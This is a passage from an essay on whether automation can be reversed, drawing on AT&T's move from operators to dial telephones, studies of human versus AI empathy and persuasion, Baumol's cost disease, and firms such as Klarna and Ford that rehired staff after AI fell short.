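In early telephone exchanges, callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator plugged a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889. The story goes that the local operator was married to one of his competitors and sent her husband calls meant for Strowger. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little and gave no better service. The company did not recommend machines for large cities until 1917, and it installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in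 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, closed in 1978.

AT&T had strong reasons to hurry. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can make over a billion connections. Big cities therefore needed more operators per subscriber, and better ones. By the 1920s operators made up over half the staff of AT&T, the country's largest employer. One observer warned in 1930 that at the present rate the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

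Telephone operators did much more than plug in wires, and AT&T had designed the rest of its system around them. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who had the wrong number. Telephones had no dials. A subscriber's number in a large city was the name of an exchange followed by four digits, which a person could say to an operator but couldn't dial. AT&T printed letters beside the digits on the new dials so that callers could dial the first letters of the name. It also had to rewire exchanges or put up new buildings, issue new telephones and directories, rework its accounts, and get regulators to approve new prices. It used newspaper notices and films in cinemas to teach the public to dial.

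Feigenbaum and Gross model this with one task, such as switching, that enters into every other activity. Each activity, such as billing, consists of its own task and a share of switching, and it costs less if people do both or machines do both. The numbers below are invented but follow the model's formula. The activity has a base cost of 1, and using the same method for both tasks saves 0.15. In the first row, each task done by machine also saves 0.1. In the second row, machines have become worse than people, and each task done by machine adds 0.05.

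| Cost of the activity | People do both tasks | People do one, machines the other | Machines do both tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines are better | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Machines are worse | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In the first row, full automation is by far the cheapest option, but a company that mechanises only its switching raises its costs from 0.85 to 0.90. It has to convert everything, and pay for all the equipment, before it gains anything. Feigenbaum and Gross explain AT&T's early delay this way.

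They don't discuss a return to operators, but the second row, where the machines have become worse, suggests what would happen. A company that had never automated would stay with people. A company that has automated pays 0.95, and if it gives only the switching back to people, its cost rises to 1.05. It would have to change everything again before it gained anything, so the interdependence that first discouraged automation would now discourage reversing it. This is an inference from the model, and AT&T's history can't confirm it, because the machines kept improving and the company never had a reason to go back.

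Interdependence explains only part of the ninety years. Once AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, small towns still had to wait, because switching by hand was cheap where there were few subscribers. In Feigenbaum and Gross's sample, 98% of the fifty largest cities had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with only 7% of cities ranked below 500. AT&T's monopoly seems a less likely cause of the delay, because its regulators let it raise prices to pay for new equipment, which gave it a reason to buy more. State-owned telephone services were also no faster. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 but didn't close its last manual one until 1976, and Australia took until 1991.

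The slow spread also shows that the two methods could coexist. AT&T built partly mechanical switchboards to link manual exchanges with automatic ones, so an operator on Santa Catalina Island could work for decades in a network that was otherwise automatic. A bank could do the same by keeping one branch that judges loans by hand and making sure its decisions fit the bank's other systems. The branch would cost more to run, but it would give the bank a starting point if it wanted to go back to judging loans by hand.

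Callers lost no decisions to the new machines, since a dial exchange connects whatever number the caller chooses. If the story about Strowger is true, they even gained some power, because nobody could divert their calls any more. The telephone exchange resembles Kelly's printing press in that people can't remove it, but it doesn't make their decisions for them.

### What happened to the operators

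The operators themselves fared worse. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross followed them through the census and compared them with similar women, and with operators in cities that had not yet switched to dial service. When a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Ten years later, the women who had been operators before the change were about 8 percentage points less likely to work as one than they would otherwise have been. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Of those who were working, roughly one in ten were in a lower-paying occupation because of the change.

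The overall employment rate of the younger women who came after them didn't fall. Operating a switchboard had provided around 2% of young women's jobs, but offices hired more typists and secretaries, and restaurants hired more staff. The rate did fall in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had left little demand for workers.

This recovery made a return less likely, because within a generation the women who might have staffed the switchboards had other careers. Feigenbaum and Gross found that telephone companies took on more mechanics, clerks and electrical engineers after a changeover. The companies also kept some operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and these operators tended to be older than before. AT&T could therefore still connect some calls by hand, but it had lost the ability to connect most of them that way, which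 would have taken hundreds of thousands of people.

### A threshold that nobody has measured

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, considers governments that rely on AI able to match people at most intellectual work. The paper proposes the term "reversibility threshold" for the point at which the loss of human expertise becomes permanent. Institutions can rebuild that expertise by normal means until they reach the threshold, after which rebuilding would take so much money for so long that no institution would choose it over using the AI.

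Suppose the bank's officers are still worth 1.0 a year, but the software's value has fallen to 0.8. Going back to officers would gain the bank 0.2 a year, so if it looks three years ahead, it will pay up to 0.6 to do so. Suppose also that the cost of going back is 0.1 just after the bank adopts the software, and rises by 0.1 a year as the bank closes offices and other firms change their systems. After five years the cost reaches 0.6, and from then on the bank won't go back.

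The threshold can move, however, as Sahoo accepts. If the software's value drops to 0.4, going back is worth 1.8 over three years, and the bank could still return after 17 years. If its managers look six years ahead instead of three, they will pay 1.2 to return even when the software is worth 0.8. Sahoo leaves the threshold's level in real institutions as a question for research.

In the paper's simulations, institutions cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. These figures are outputs of the model, not measurements. In the model, an institution loses 8% of its capacity a year if it delegates everything, and another 9% if the capacity goes unused. With both losses, it has about 6% left after 15 years. But the equation has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise, whatever anyone spends. As long as delegation continues, capacity must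 eventually fall below any threshold. Sahoo presents the existence of a threshold under all assumptions as a robust result, but the equation guarantees it.

The evidence behind the rates is weak too. Sahoo cites Lewandowsky and colleagues' *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the claim that people lose 10 to 20% of a complex skill per month without practice. The historical test uses American federal spending on prevention, which by Sahoo's count fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Spending can fall for many reasons, and the figures don't show whether machines played a part or what it would have cost to restore the lost expertise.

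### Switching the machine off to find out

Sahoo suggests watching signs such as how long experts stay in their posts and how often people challenge the AI's recommendations. Rates of disagreement are hard to interpret, as with the two officers who each overruled the software 3% of the time. An organisation can more directly measure its ability to go back to working without the machine. It can count the staff who could run the service by hand, time how long they take to restore it, and hold drills in which it switches the machine off and records what happens.

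Suppose the bank runs a drill, announcing one Tuesday morning that the software will be off until Friday. It has three people left who can judge a loan, and they can handle 72 of the 400 daily applications, or 18%. At that rate, a real outage of ten working days would leave 3,280 applicants without an answer. The drill would also reveal problems that a staff list doesn't show. The three may be unable to open applicants' files without the software, or may find that the salary service accepts requests only from a program. The bank could then estimate the cost of each repair, and would have a first measurement of how far it is from the threshold.

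Most organisations learn this from accidents. After a cyberattack in April 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders on 25 April and resumed on 10 June with only part of its range. Its shops stayed open, but staff had to run parts of the food business by hand. In May the company told investors that this had led to gaps on the shelves and extra waste and transport costs. It expected the attack to reduce the year's operating profit by about £300 million, before insurance and savings elsewhere.

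People could still move food to the shops without the computers, though less reliably and at greater expense. The website had no manual substitute, so customers who wanted a coat had to go to a shop or to a competitor.

Going back to manual work for good could cost more or less than the £300 million. A retailer that knew its computers would never return could hire people and reorganise its warehouses, which would make manual work cheaper than it was in those weeks. But staff and customers tolerate things in an emergency that they wouldn't accept for years. A yearly drill avoids part of this difficulty, because the bank can compare each year's results with those of earlier drills. If its officers handle 72 applications a day in the first year and 50 in the third, going back to manual work is getting harder, even if the software has never failed.

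## Whether the wish for human contact holds automation back

The applicants at the imaginary bank have so far wanted a quick loan at a low rate, and have not minded whether a person or a program granted it. In a contact service, however, a person's presence or attention is part of what the customer wants. A widow who asks a priest to pray with her would not get the same thing from a recording of the prayer. A patient who wants company before an operation would not get it from a monitor that takes his pulse more accurately.

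The bank buys software once it is worth more than the officers' work, and each improvement brings that point nearer. But if human contact is part of the service itself in care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and worship, machines might never reach that point there, however good they became. People would then keep this work even if machines did everything else better. This would also answer part of the gradual disempowerment argument, which depends on economies no longer needing people.

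### What the contact does

For *The Last Human Job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh studied physicians, teachers, chaplains, therapists, caregivers, hairdressers and others. She calls the work they share "connective labor", which she describes in a Q&A with UVA Today as the work of seeing the other person. It relies on empathy, the spontaneity of human contact and two people recognising each other's humanity. Pugh draws on over 110 interviews and 300 hours of observation, gathered over five years of fieldwork according to the Australian magazine Inside Story.

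On this account, other parts of the work depend on human contact. A patient who feels that his doctor has noticed his fear may admit that he stopped taking his pills. A pupil may attempt a hard problem because her teacher expects her to manage it. If a hospital replaced the doctor's questions with a form, it would get most of the same answers, but the patient might not admit that he had stopped taking his pills.

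La Vie des idées (2025), reviewing the book, describes this work as generally invisible. This makes the wish for human contact a weaker check on automation, since a manager who counts appointments can cut the conversation without seeing any loss in the figures. Some of the benefit also goes to people outside the conversation. As Inside Story explains the idea, many such encounters add up to the "connective tissue" of a society, so decisions to standardise work affect how strong that tissue is. Customers have little reason to pay for this wider benefit, so demand for contact could be lower than its full value justifies.

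Fieldwork of this kind can show what human attention does for customers, but not how much they would miss it if a machine took over. Practitioners also have some incentive to believe that nothing could replace them. Experiments are better suited to measuring what customers would miss.

### The same reply under two labels

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Any difference in how the two groups rated the replies must therefore come from who they believed had written them.

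In the preprint of *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), people rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. They also felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The result held across reply lengths, delays and AI models. Some participants suspected without prompting that their human partner had used AI, and they also rated the replies lower.

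The label mattered more for some kinds of reply than for others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the two groups gave almost the same ratings to replies that only showed an understanding of the person's feelings. Their ratings differed when the reply claimed to share those feelings or to care. This fits the argument, because a program can display understanding in a text, but the reader has to believe that somebody behind it cares.

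The experiments hold the words constant, but a customer choosing between a person and a chatbot gets different words from each. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an earlier study that varied both the real author and the label. AI's replies generally made people feel more heard, but the AI label lowered the ratings. When the labels were truthful, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and by humans. If AI writes better now than it did in that study, people may feel more heard by it even when they know it is AI.

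### Choosing a person and waiting for one

People outside a laboratory usually know whether they are talking to a chatbot and can choose whether to do so. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave participants that choice in the four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then chose a reply from one of two accurately labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". In the fourth, they described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them.

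| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Human reply chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% |
| Second | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% |
| Third | 195 | Well-rated online writers and trained crisis responders | 62.1% |
| Fourth, own experiences | 148 | People recruited online | 58.4% |

People preferred a human reply in all four studies, yet they rated the AI replies higher after reading them. The difference in ratings was nearly 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and about 0.2 in the third, where the human replies were better. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI ratings come from occasions when they felt like asking an AI, which may account for some of the difference.

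Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies, and they felt more cared for when they thought the author had made an effort. So a human author may have an advantage mainly when he seems to have made one. A nurse with three minutes per patient, or a loan officer with 72 seconds per file, can hardly give that impression. The alternative to the machine is the attention people actually get, which may fall well short of the attention Pugh describes.

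A preference of about 58 to 42 is also modest, given that the experiment favoured people by making their replies as quick as the AI's and no more expensive. In the fourth study, about a quarter of participants chose AI for most of their own troubles. But the human replies were single messages from strangers, and a friend or a familiar doctor might do much better.

Some people say they would accept a long delay for a human reply. Nautilus reports an experiment by Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, in which 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years. This figure reflects what people said they would do, since nobody can have waited that long during the experiment. The Harvard Business School AI Institute adds that some chose to wait just to have a person read their story, without getting a reply. A better-written AI reply could not satisfy that wish. Those who chose the AI mostly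 wanted speed or were curious.

### When buyers prefer human work

For goods, buyers' preference for human labour depends on what the product is for. In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2020) asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed, and to rate whether they would prefer a person or a supervised robot to do it. They told the students that the results would be identical. On a scale from 1 (robot) to 6 (person), the average was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one.

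In another experiment, 201 people chose how a manufacturer should make their new glasses, at the same price either way. They preferred human work for the frames, with an average of 4.47 on the same kind of scale. For the lenses, the average was 3.69, which was not distinguishable from indifference. Frames express something about the wearer, and Granulo and colleagues found that people's wish for unique frames explained part of the difference, while a wish for quality or for a product made "full of love" did not.

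These buyers did not expect to meet anybody, so their preference isn't a wish for contact. People associate machines with sameness, which is a fault in a tattoo but could be an advantage in some services that involve contact, such as giving injections or grading exams. Granulo and colleagues suggest that the preference for people might reverse where precision matters most.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and none required anyone to pay more for human work. When prices are equal, even a slight preference for a person decides the choice. Loan applicants who slightly preferred talking to an officer would choose one in such a test, but the loan desk would still fail in the market if the officer added 300 to the cost of a loan.

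*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about what they would hand over to AI and what they would pay for it. Those who trusted AI more, or preferred automation more, were more likely to say they would pay something each month, but neither attitude significantly predicted the amount among those willing to pay. The highest median was $8.99 a month, for help with professional work, and even these amounts are only what people said they would pay. The survey concerned AI services, but a stated preference for dealing with a person may likewise not show how much someone would actually pay to do so.

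### Why human services take more of the budget

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why some services become more expensive as the rest of the economy automates, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Four musicians need as long to play a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times as much per hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or too few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods.

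Suppose a clinic spends 50 on reading scans and 50 on nursing. Each patient needs one scan and one hour with a nurse, and neither can replace the other. Software then cuts the cost of reading the scans from 50 to 5. The clinic now spends 55 on the same patients, 91% of it on nursing.

This result is the economic case for expecting human work to survive. Automation lowers the cost of what machines can do, so a larger share of spending goes to what they can't. But the nurses in this example have no more work or pay than before. Their share rose only because the clinic spends less on everything else. If the clinic uses the 45 it saved to treat more patients in the same way, it can treat 82% more of them and needs 82% more nursing. If the owners keep the savings, it needs no extra nursing.

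Pay may rise as well. If wages double across the economy, nursing the original patients would cost 100, and the clinic would need 105 to treat them. A society whose income has also doubled can afford this, even though nursing looks alarmingly expensive, but a patient who has lost their job to a machine may not be able to.

### What happens if a machine will do

The 91% figure depends on assuming that the clinic must use the two services in fixed proportion. Economists measure how readily buyers switch between services with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If the price of the human service rises by 1% relative to the automated one, the ratio of human to automated service that buyers choose falls by about *σ* per cent. At *σ* = 0 the ratio doesn't change, as assumed for the clinic.

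Both services started with equal shares of spending, and the price of the human one has since risen tenfold relative to the automated one. If *σ* stays constant, the ratio of human to automated quantity falls by a factor of 10^*σ*, so the ratio of human to automated spending becomes 10^(1 − *σ*).

| Elasticity *σ* | Human spending per 1 of automated spending | Human share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
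| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% |

For scans and nursing, *σ* is presumably close to 0, since reading a scan doesn't comfort the patient. It could be far higher for conversation with a nurse and conversation with a chatbot. When the machine's price falls, spending shifts towards people if *σ* is below 1 and away from them if it is above 1. Baumol's argument therefore can't settle whether people will accept machines in contact services, because it already assumes an answer.

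The cost disease also makes the wish for contact more expensive to satisfy. Suppose a client values an hour with a human therapist at $20 more than an hour with a chatbot, and the therapist charges $50. While the chatbot costs $35, the difference is $15, and she goes to the therapist. When it costs $5, the difference is $45, and she uses the chatbot, though she prefers the therapist as much as before. In an experiment with equal prices, she would choose the therapist every time, so the result would not predict her switch.

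### Comfort from a chatbot

Many people already use machines for company. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) treats users' emotional bonds with products such as Replika and Character.ai as a serious challenge to the idea that machines cannot replace relational work. It argues that these companions fill a gap where no human alternative existed, and that a professional offers something different because she chose to be there, has moral agency and is accountable for what she does.

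The distinction is reasonable, but the choice experiments suggest that people don't turn to AI only when nobody else is there. In the fourth study by Wenger and colleagues, people chose the AI for about 42% of their situations even though a human reply was free and available. The number of people without a human alternative will also grow if therapists become more expensive or their waiting lists get longer, and those people will turn to AI companions.

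People may also get some of what they need from the talking itself. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which a 25-minute conversation about feelings benefited people emotionally and psychologically whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. Human contact may be part of what a customer wants, but it may affect how she feels afterwards less than she expects.

Wenger and colleagues suggest that good experiences with AI may reduce people's reluctance to use it. If so, *σ* may rise as people get used to machines, and today's reluctance would be a poor guide to demand in twenty years. But their participants did not rate AI clearly ahead of skilled human writers on authenticity or on feeling connected to the author, so even people who are used to AI may still want a human for some parts of the service.

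### Shops without cashiers and taxis without drivers

UVA Today acknowledges that self-checkout, an older case, can save time and money and spare customers an awkward interaction. For someone who has a headache or is buying something embarrassing, the cashier's attention is worse than none. Pugh objects that people lose valuable social contact this way, even if each is glad to get home sooner.

It is hard to infer what shoppers want from how many use self-checkout, because the shop decides how many tills to staff. Someone who joins a queue of one at the machine when the only open till has a queue of nine may have wanted a cashier. Similarly, telephone subscribers had no choice about doing part of the operator's work after the switch to dial telephones.

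Customers who prefer machines can also cause everyone else to lose the cashier. Suppose a staffed till costs a shop 100 a day and serves 100 people, so it costs 1 per customer. If 60 of them move to the machines, the till costs 2.50 for each of the remaining 40. Even if those 40 would each pay up to 2 for a cashier, twice the original cost, the shop would lose money on the till and close it.

Some taxi riders in San Francisco pay more for a driverless car even though they could choose one with a driver. According to EVMagz, the price-comparison app Obi collected nearly 90,000 offers there between 25 March and 25 April 2025. A ride with Waymo, Google's driverless service, cost $20.43 on average, while Uber cost $15.58 and Lyft $14.44. Molla reports in *As the race for autonomy heats up* that Waymo cost about $11 more than Lyft during peak hours. Obi's chief revenue officer attributed riders'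 willingness to pay partly to novelty and partly to a preference for sometimes riding without a driver.

These are prices that the companies quoted, and the data don't record which offers people accepted. A high price also doesn't mean that most riders prefer a car without a driver, because a company with few cars can charge more and still fill them with the keenest customers. In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo's Entry into the Rideshare Market Released* summarises a survey by Obi in which 70% of those who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft. But these people had chosen to try it, and only 42.7% of all respondents were willing to pay a premium. Obi later reported that Waymo's premium had narrowed to between 12 and 27%, partly because Waymo had cut its prices and partly because Uber and Lyft had raised theirs.

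The taxi figures show that a service can involve human contact even when contact is not what customers are paying for. Most passengers buy transport, and the driver's company comes with it whether they enjoy it or not. The wish for contact therefore does not protect every job in which people meet customers, though the taxi figures do not show that patients would pay extra for a ward without nurses.

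### Professional fundraisers against AI

Fundraising looks like a better test, since charities pay people to win over strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with the AI or a canvasser, or had an unrelated chat with an AI, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

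Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The donations were real, so they are better evidence of behaviour than a questionnaire, though money just earned in a study is easy to give away. About four and a half months later, when participants had a new bonus to divide, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

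However, the canvassers typed their messages instead of meeting anyone in person, and they couldn't paste in text they had prepared. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The experiment therefore compares the messages but doesn't test the effects of a human presence or of knowing that a person is there, which the case for contact services depends on. Canvassers might do better in person.

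How much better is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Their other experiments, on political opinions, suggest that the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage might therefore shrink in spoken conversation, because people can't listen as fast as the AI can write.

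The wish for human contact holds back automation most reliably when the person who wants the contact also pays for it and can go elsewhere. A charity, for example, pays its canvassers to bring in donations, so if donors would rather talk to a person but give more to a machine, the charity has a reason to use the machine. Similarly, a care home resident whose bill the council pays may want human attention very much but have little influence over how much of it the home buys.

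### Contact is not control

Even where customers keep people in their jobs, those people need not make the decisions. At the loan desk, suppose that talking with an officer is worth an extra 0.4 a year to the bank, after costs, because it keeps customers loyal. The officers' work was worth 1.0 without this, so officers who both talk to customers and judge loans are worth 1.4, and software worth 1.2 is no longer good enough to replace them. If the bank had automated anyway and the officers' lending skill had decayed to 0.5, they would still be worth 0.9 with the conversation included. This would raise the return threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, so the bank would go back to using officers sooner.

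But the bank can also keep an officer to talk with applicants and let the software decide. That is worth 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, more than either the officers or the software alone. The bank now gets the 0.4 whether the officer or the software decides, so it doesn't affect which one the bank chooses. The bank will hand the decision to the software once the software is worth more than 1.0, and take it back only if that value falls below 0.5, just as it would if no customer cared about contact. Applicants still meet an officer, but she only talks with them and tells them what the software decided.

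Contact and judgement can therefore come in any combination:

| | A person decides | Software decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The customer meets a person** | A therapist chooses what to ask next | A clerk explains a refusal she can't change |
| **The customer meets nobody** | A doctor reads scans in a back room | A phone app grants the loan |

The wish for human contact does not protect the doctor in the back room, even though her decisions matter a great deal. It protects the clerk's job but not her authority. A nurse could end up in the same position as the clerk if a program decided which patients got a bed and how often she visited them, while she was still the one comforting them.

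Some businesses may be happy to let software make decisions while people provide the human contact. The Harvard Business School AI Institute advises managers to reserve human contact for escalated complaints, sensitive personnel cases and moments that call for emotional care. A customer who reaches a person this way may find someone who can overturn the software's decision, or someone who can only apologise for it. Firms that restored human customer service after relying on chatbots, as Klarna did, could have brought back either kind of role. A sympathetic clerk might even make customers less likely to challenge the decision, because they feel heard.

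Keeping loan officers only to talk to applicants doesn't preserve their lending skill either, because they get no practice in judging who should get a loan, though they would be easier to retrain than officers who have left the bank.

The wish for human contact keeps decisions with people when customers want a person to make them. A therapist's client is paying for someone to work out what is troubling her, and choosing the next question is part of that work. A therapist who read out questions from a program would be giving her less. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, people who suspected that AI had helped with a human reply found it less empathic. That gives a clinic a reason to leave the choice of words to its therapists if clients can find out about the program, and a reason to hide the program if they can't.

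Buyers may want a human decision even if they never meet the person who makes it. In an experiment by Granulo and colleagues, 322 people chose between two machine-printed posters of a skull, one designed by a person and the other by an algorithm. They preferred the human design, more strongly when the poster was for decorating an office than when it was for teaching patients anatomy. They wanted a person to choose what to make, and that choice is what a firm hands over when it delegates.

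Responsibility is another reason to keep people in some jobs. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* distinguishes relational work, which clients want a person to do, from accountability work, in which the law requires a licensed person to answer for the result even if AI helped produce it. A therapist does both, so clients' wishes and the law each protect the job from automation. But a professional without the time and power to change a decision is only a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they don't control.

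The same paper points out that women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate share of care work, and that their pay may not rise even if the price of human care does. Their position would probably be even weaker if software made the decisions. A care home can more easily replace a carer who follows instructions on a screen than one whose judgement it relies on, so she has less power to demand higher pay or refuse an instruction she thinks is wrong.

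A bank could test whether meetings with its officers affect loan decisions by offering them to a random half of 1,000 refused applicants and giving the other half only a complaint form. If 60 people in the first group eventually get a loan and 20 in the second, the meetings changed about 40 decisions. The bank would then have to check the files to see whether the officer overruled the software or entered a missing payslip and ran it again. If 20 people in each group get a loan, the applicants may have valued the meetings, but the meetings did not affect who got a loan.

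## Firms that gave work back to people

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after putting an AI voice bot on its phone lines, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. On 21 August it cancelled the job cuts. A few other well-known firms have also made reversals, giving people back a task or decision they had handed to a machine. Whether these cases are evidence against the idea that automation only goes one way depends on what had failed, how much work came back, and how long the firms had waited.

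According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles They Thought Robots*, the Australian Finance Sector Union disputed the bank's figure, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. The bank then admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had never been redundant.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week should have raised doubts. On Australia's standard 38-hour week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so those calls would fill their time only if each took 51 minutes. If each took ten minutes, the bot saved about 333 hours a week, or nine jobs. It may also have shortened the calls that still reached people, but it would have had to shorten them a lot to account for the other 36 jobs.

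The bank could easily give the work back to people because little time had passed and its staff still knew how to do it. It also helped that a union could tell the public what its members saw while answering calls. Without the union, the bank might have taken much longer to notice its mistake, or might have put up with the longer queues.

### The cases that chatbots leave over

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, relied on its chatbot far more heavily. It had advertised the chatbot as doing the work of hundreds of human agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Klarna admitted that the AI's output was "low quality", according to Thubron's *More companies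 are rehiring workers they replaced with AI after automation fails*.

Klarna kept the chatbot for routine enquiries and gave people the complicated and sensitive ones, so the reversal left most of the automation in place. It isn't clear how much customers wanted to deal with a person, since someone whose refund has gone to the wrong account may like some sympathy but mostly wants the refund.

IBM divides the work of its human resources department in a similar way. Its AskHR assistant resolves 94% of routine queries, and people handle the other 6%, including cases that need ethical judgement. Because hard cases take longer, the assistant saves less than 94% of the staff's time. Suppose a routine query takes a person three minutes and a hard one takes 45. For every 100 queries, the assistant saves 94 × 3 = 282 minutes, and people still spend 6 × 45 = 270 minutes on the rest. They would still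 be doing almost half of their earlier work, so a manager who cut 94% of the staff would soon have to hire again.

IBM's plan to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026 is more a precaution against deskilling than a return of work that AI had failed to do, although the press often lists it among the reversals. IBM cut thousands of jobs in 2025, and Thubron reports that the new positions centre on judgement, contact with customers and oversight of AI. The company's stated reason for the hiring is to keep a supply of experienced staff. IBM quotes its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, as saying that "there's no pipeline" in three to five years if the company stops hiring beginners.

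### Ford's gray beards

Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that misplaced faith in automation was partly to blame. In Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said that Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said that Ford had mistakenly thought giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce good cars. Many veterans had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve the tools, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*.

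Over three years Ford brought in 350 experienced engineers, whom it calls "gray beards". The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality* (2026) explains that Ford rehired some, promoted others and hired others for the first time. Some came from suppliers. Ford has never claimed that it dismissed all 350 because of AI, though many headlines imply it. Ford has also cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, and Poon was vague about why the experienced people had left.

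The veterans teach younger engineers, reprogram the AI tools, and run mandatory weekly reviews to look for faults in a design before it reaches the factory. While adding experienced people to work on quality, Ford also kept its automated inspection and added over 100,000 automated tests that use AI. Its vision system uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check hoses and electrical connections, and alerts an operator to correct any fault.

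This seems to have helped. J.D. Power, a market research firm, surveys buyers about problems in their first three months with a new car. Ford rose from 15th among mainstream brands in 2023, by Ford's account (2026), to 10th in 2025 and first in 2026. But Ford changed its staff, tests and working habits together, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the veterans. By late June 2026, Ford had also issued 51 recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than any other American carmaker. Galhotra answers that recalls lag behind improvements in quality, which is plausible, since a car recalled today may have been designed years ago.

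The long-term effect of Ford's changes is harder to predict. Ford is currently paying veterans both to improve its tools and to teach younger engineers. If the veterans' expertise can be built into the tools, Ford may need fewer veterans in ten years, and hiring them will have prepared the way for further automation. But Ford will still have people who can do the work when the tools fail if the younger engineers learn it from the veterans.

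### Tesla's robots

Tesla cut back its automation earlier and more publicly. In April 2018, when the company was struggling to build its Model 3 fast enough, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts. That June it set up an extra assembly line in a large tent, where workers did more by hand.

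One of Tesla's robots kept failing to place fibreglass mats on the battery packs, a job people do easily by hand. Tesla dropped the mats after finding that they made no noticeable difference to the car, which eliminated the job. From 2020 it used giant casting machines to make the Model Y's rear underbody from one or two pieces, where the Model 3's had needed about 70. People had taken back part of the assembly in 2018, but redesigning the car to suit a machine later eliminated some of the work of joining parts.

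### How many firms reverse

Reversals make good news stories, and firms that automate without regret get less attention. Their job cuts can also be much larger. Salesforce cut about 4,000 customer support jobs, leaving about 5,000, according to CX Dive. That is nearly ninety times as many jobs as Commonwealth Bank restored.

Surveys cover more firms, but most of the organisations that publish them have something to sell. Robert Half supplies staff, so it gains when employers decide they need people. It has also reported its best-known figure, 32%, in two ways. *Navigating the AI era* reports that 32% of those who had eliminated positions after adopting AI had since added them back. *The AI hiring paradox* reports that three in ten employers cut jobs and restored them, which would make the figure a share of all employers, including those that never cut anyone.

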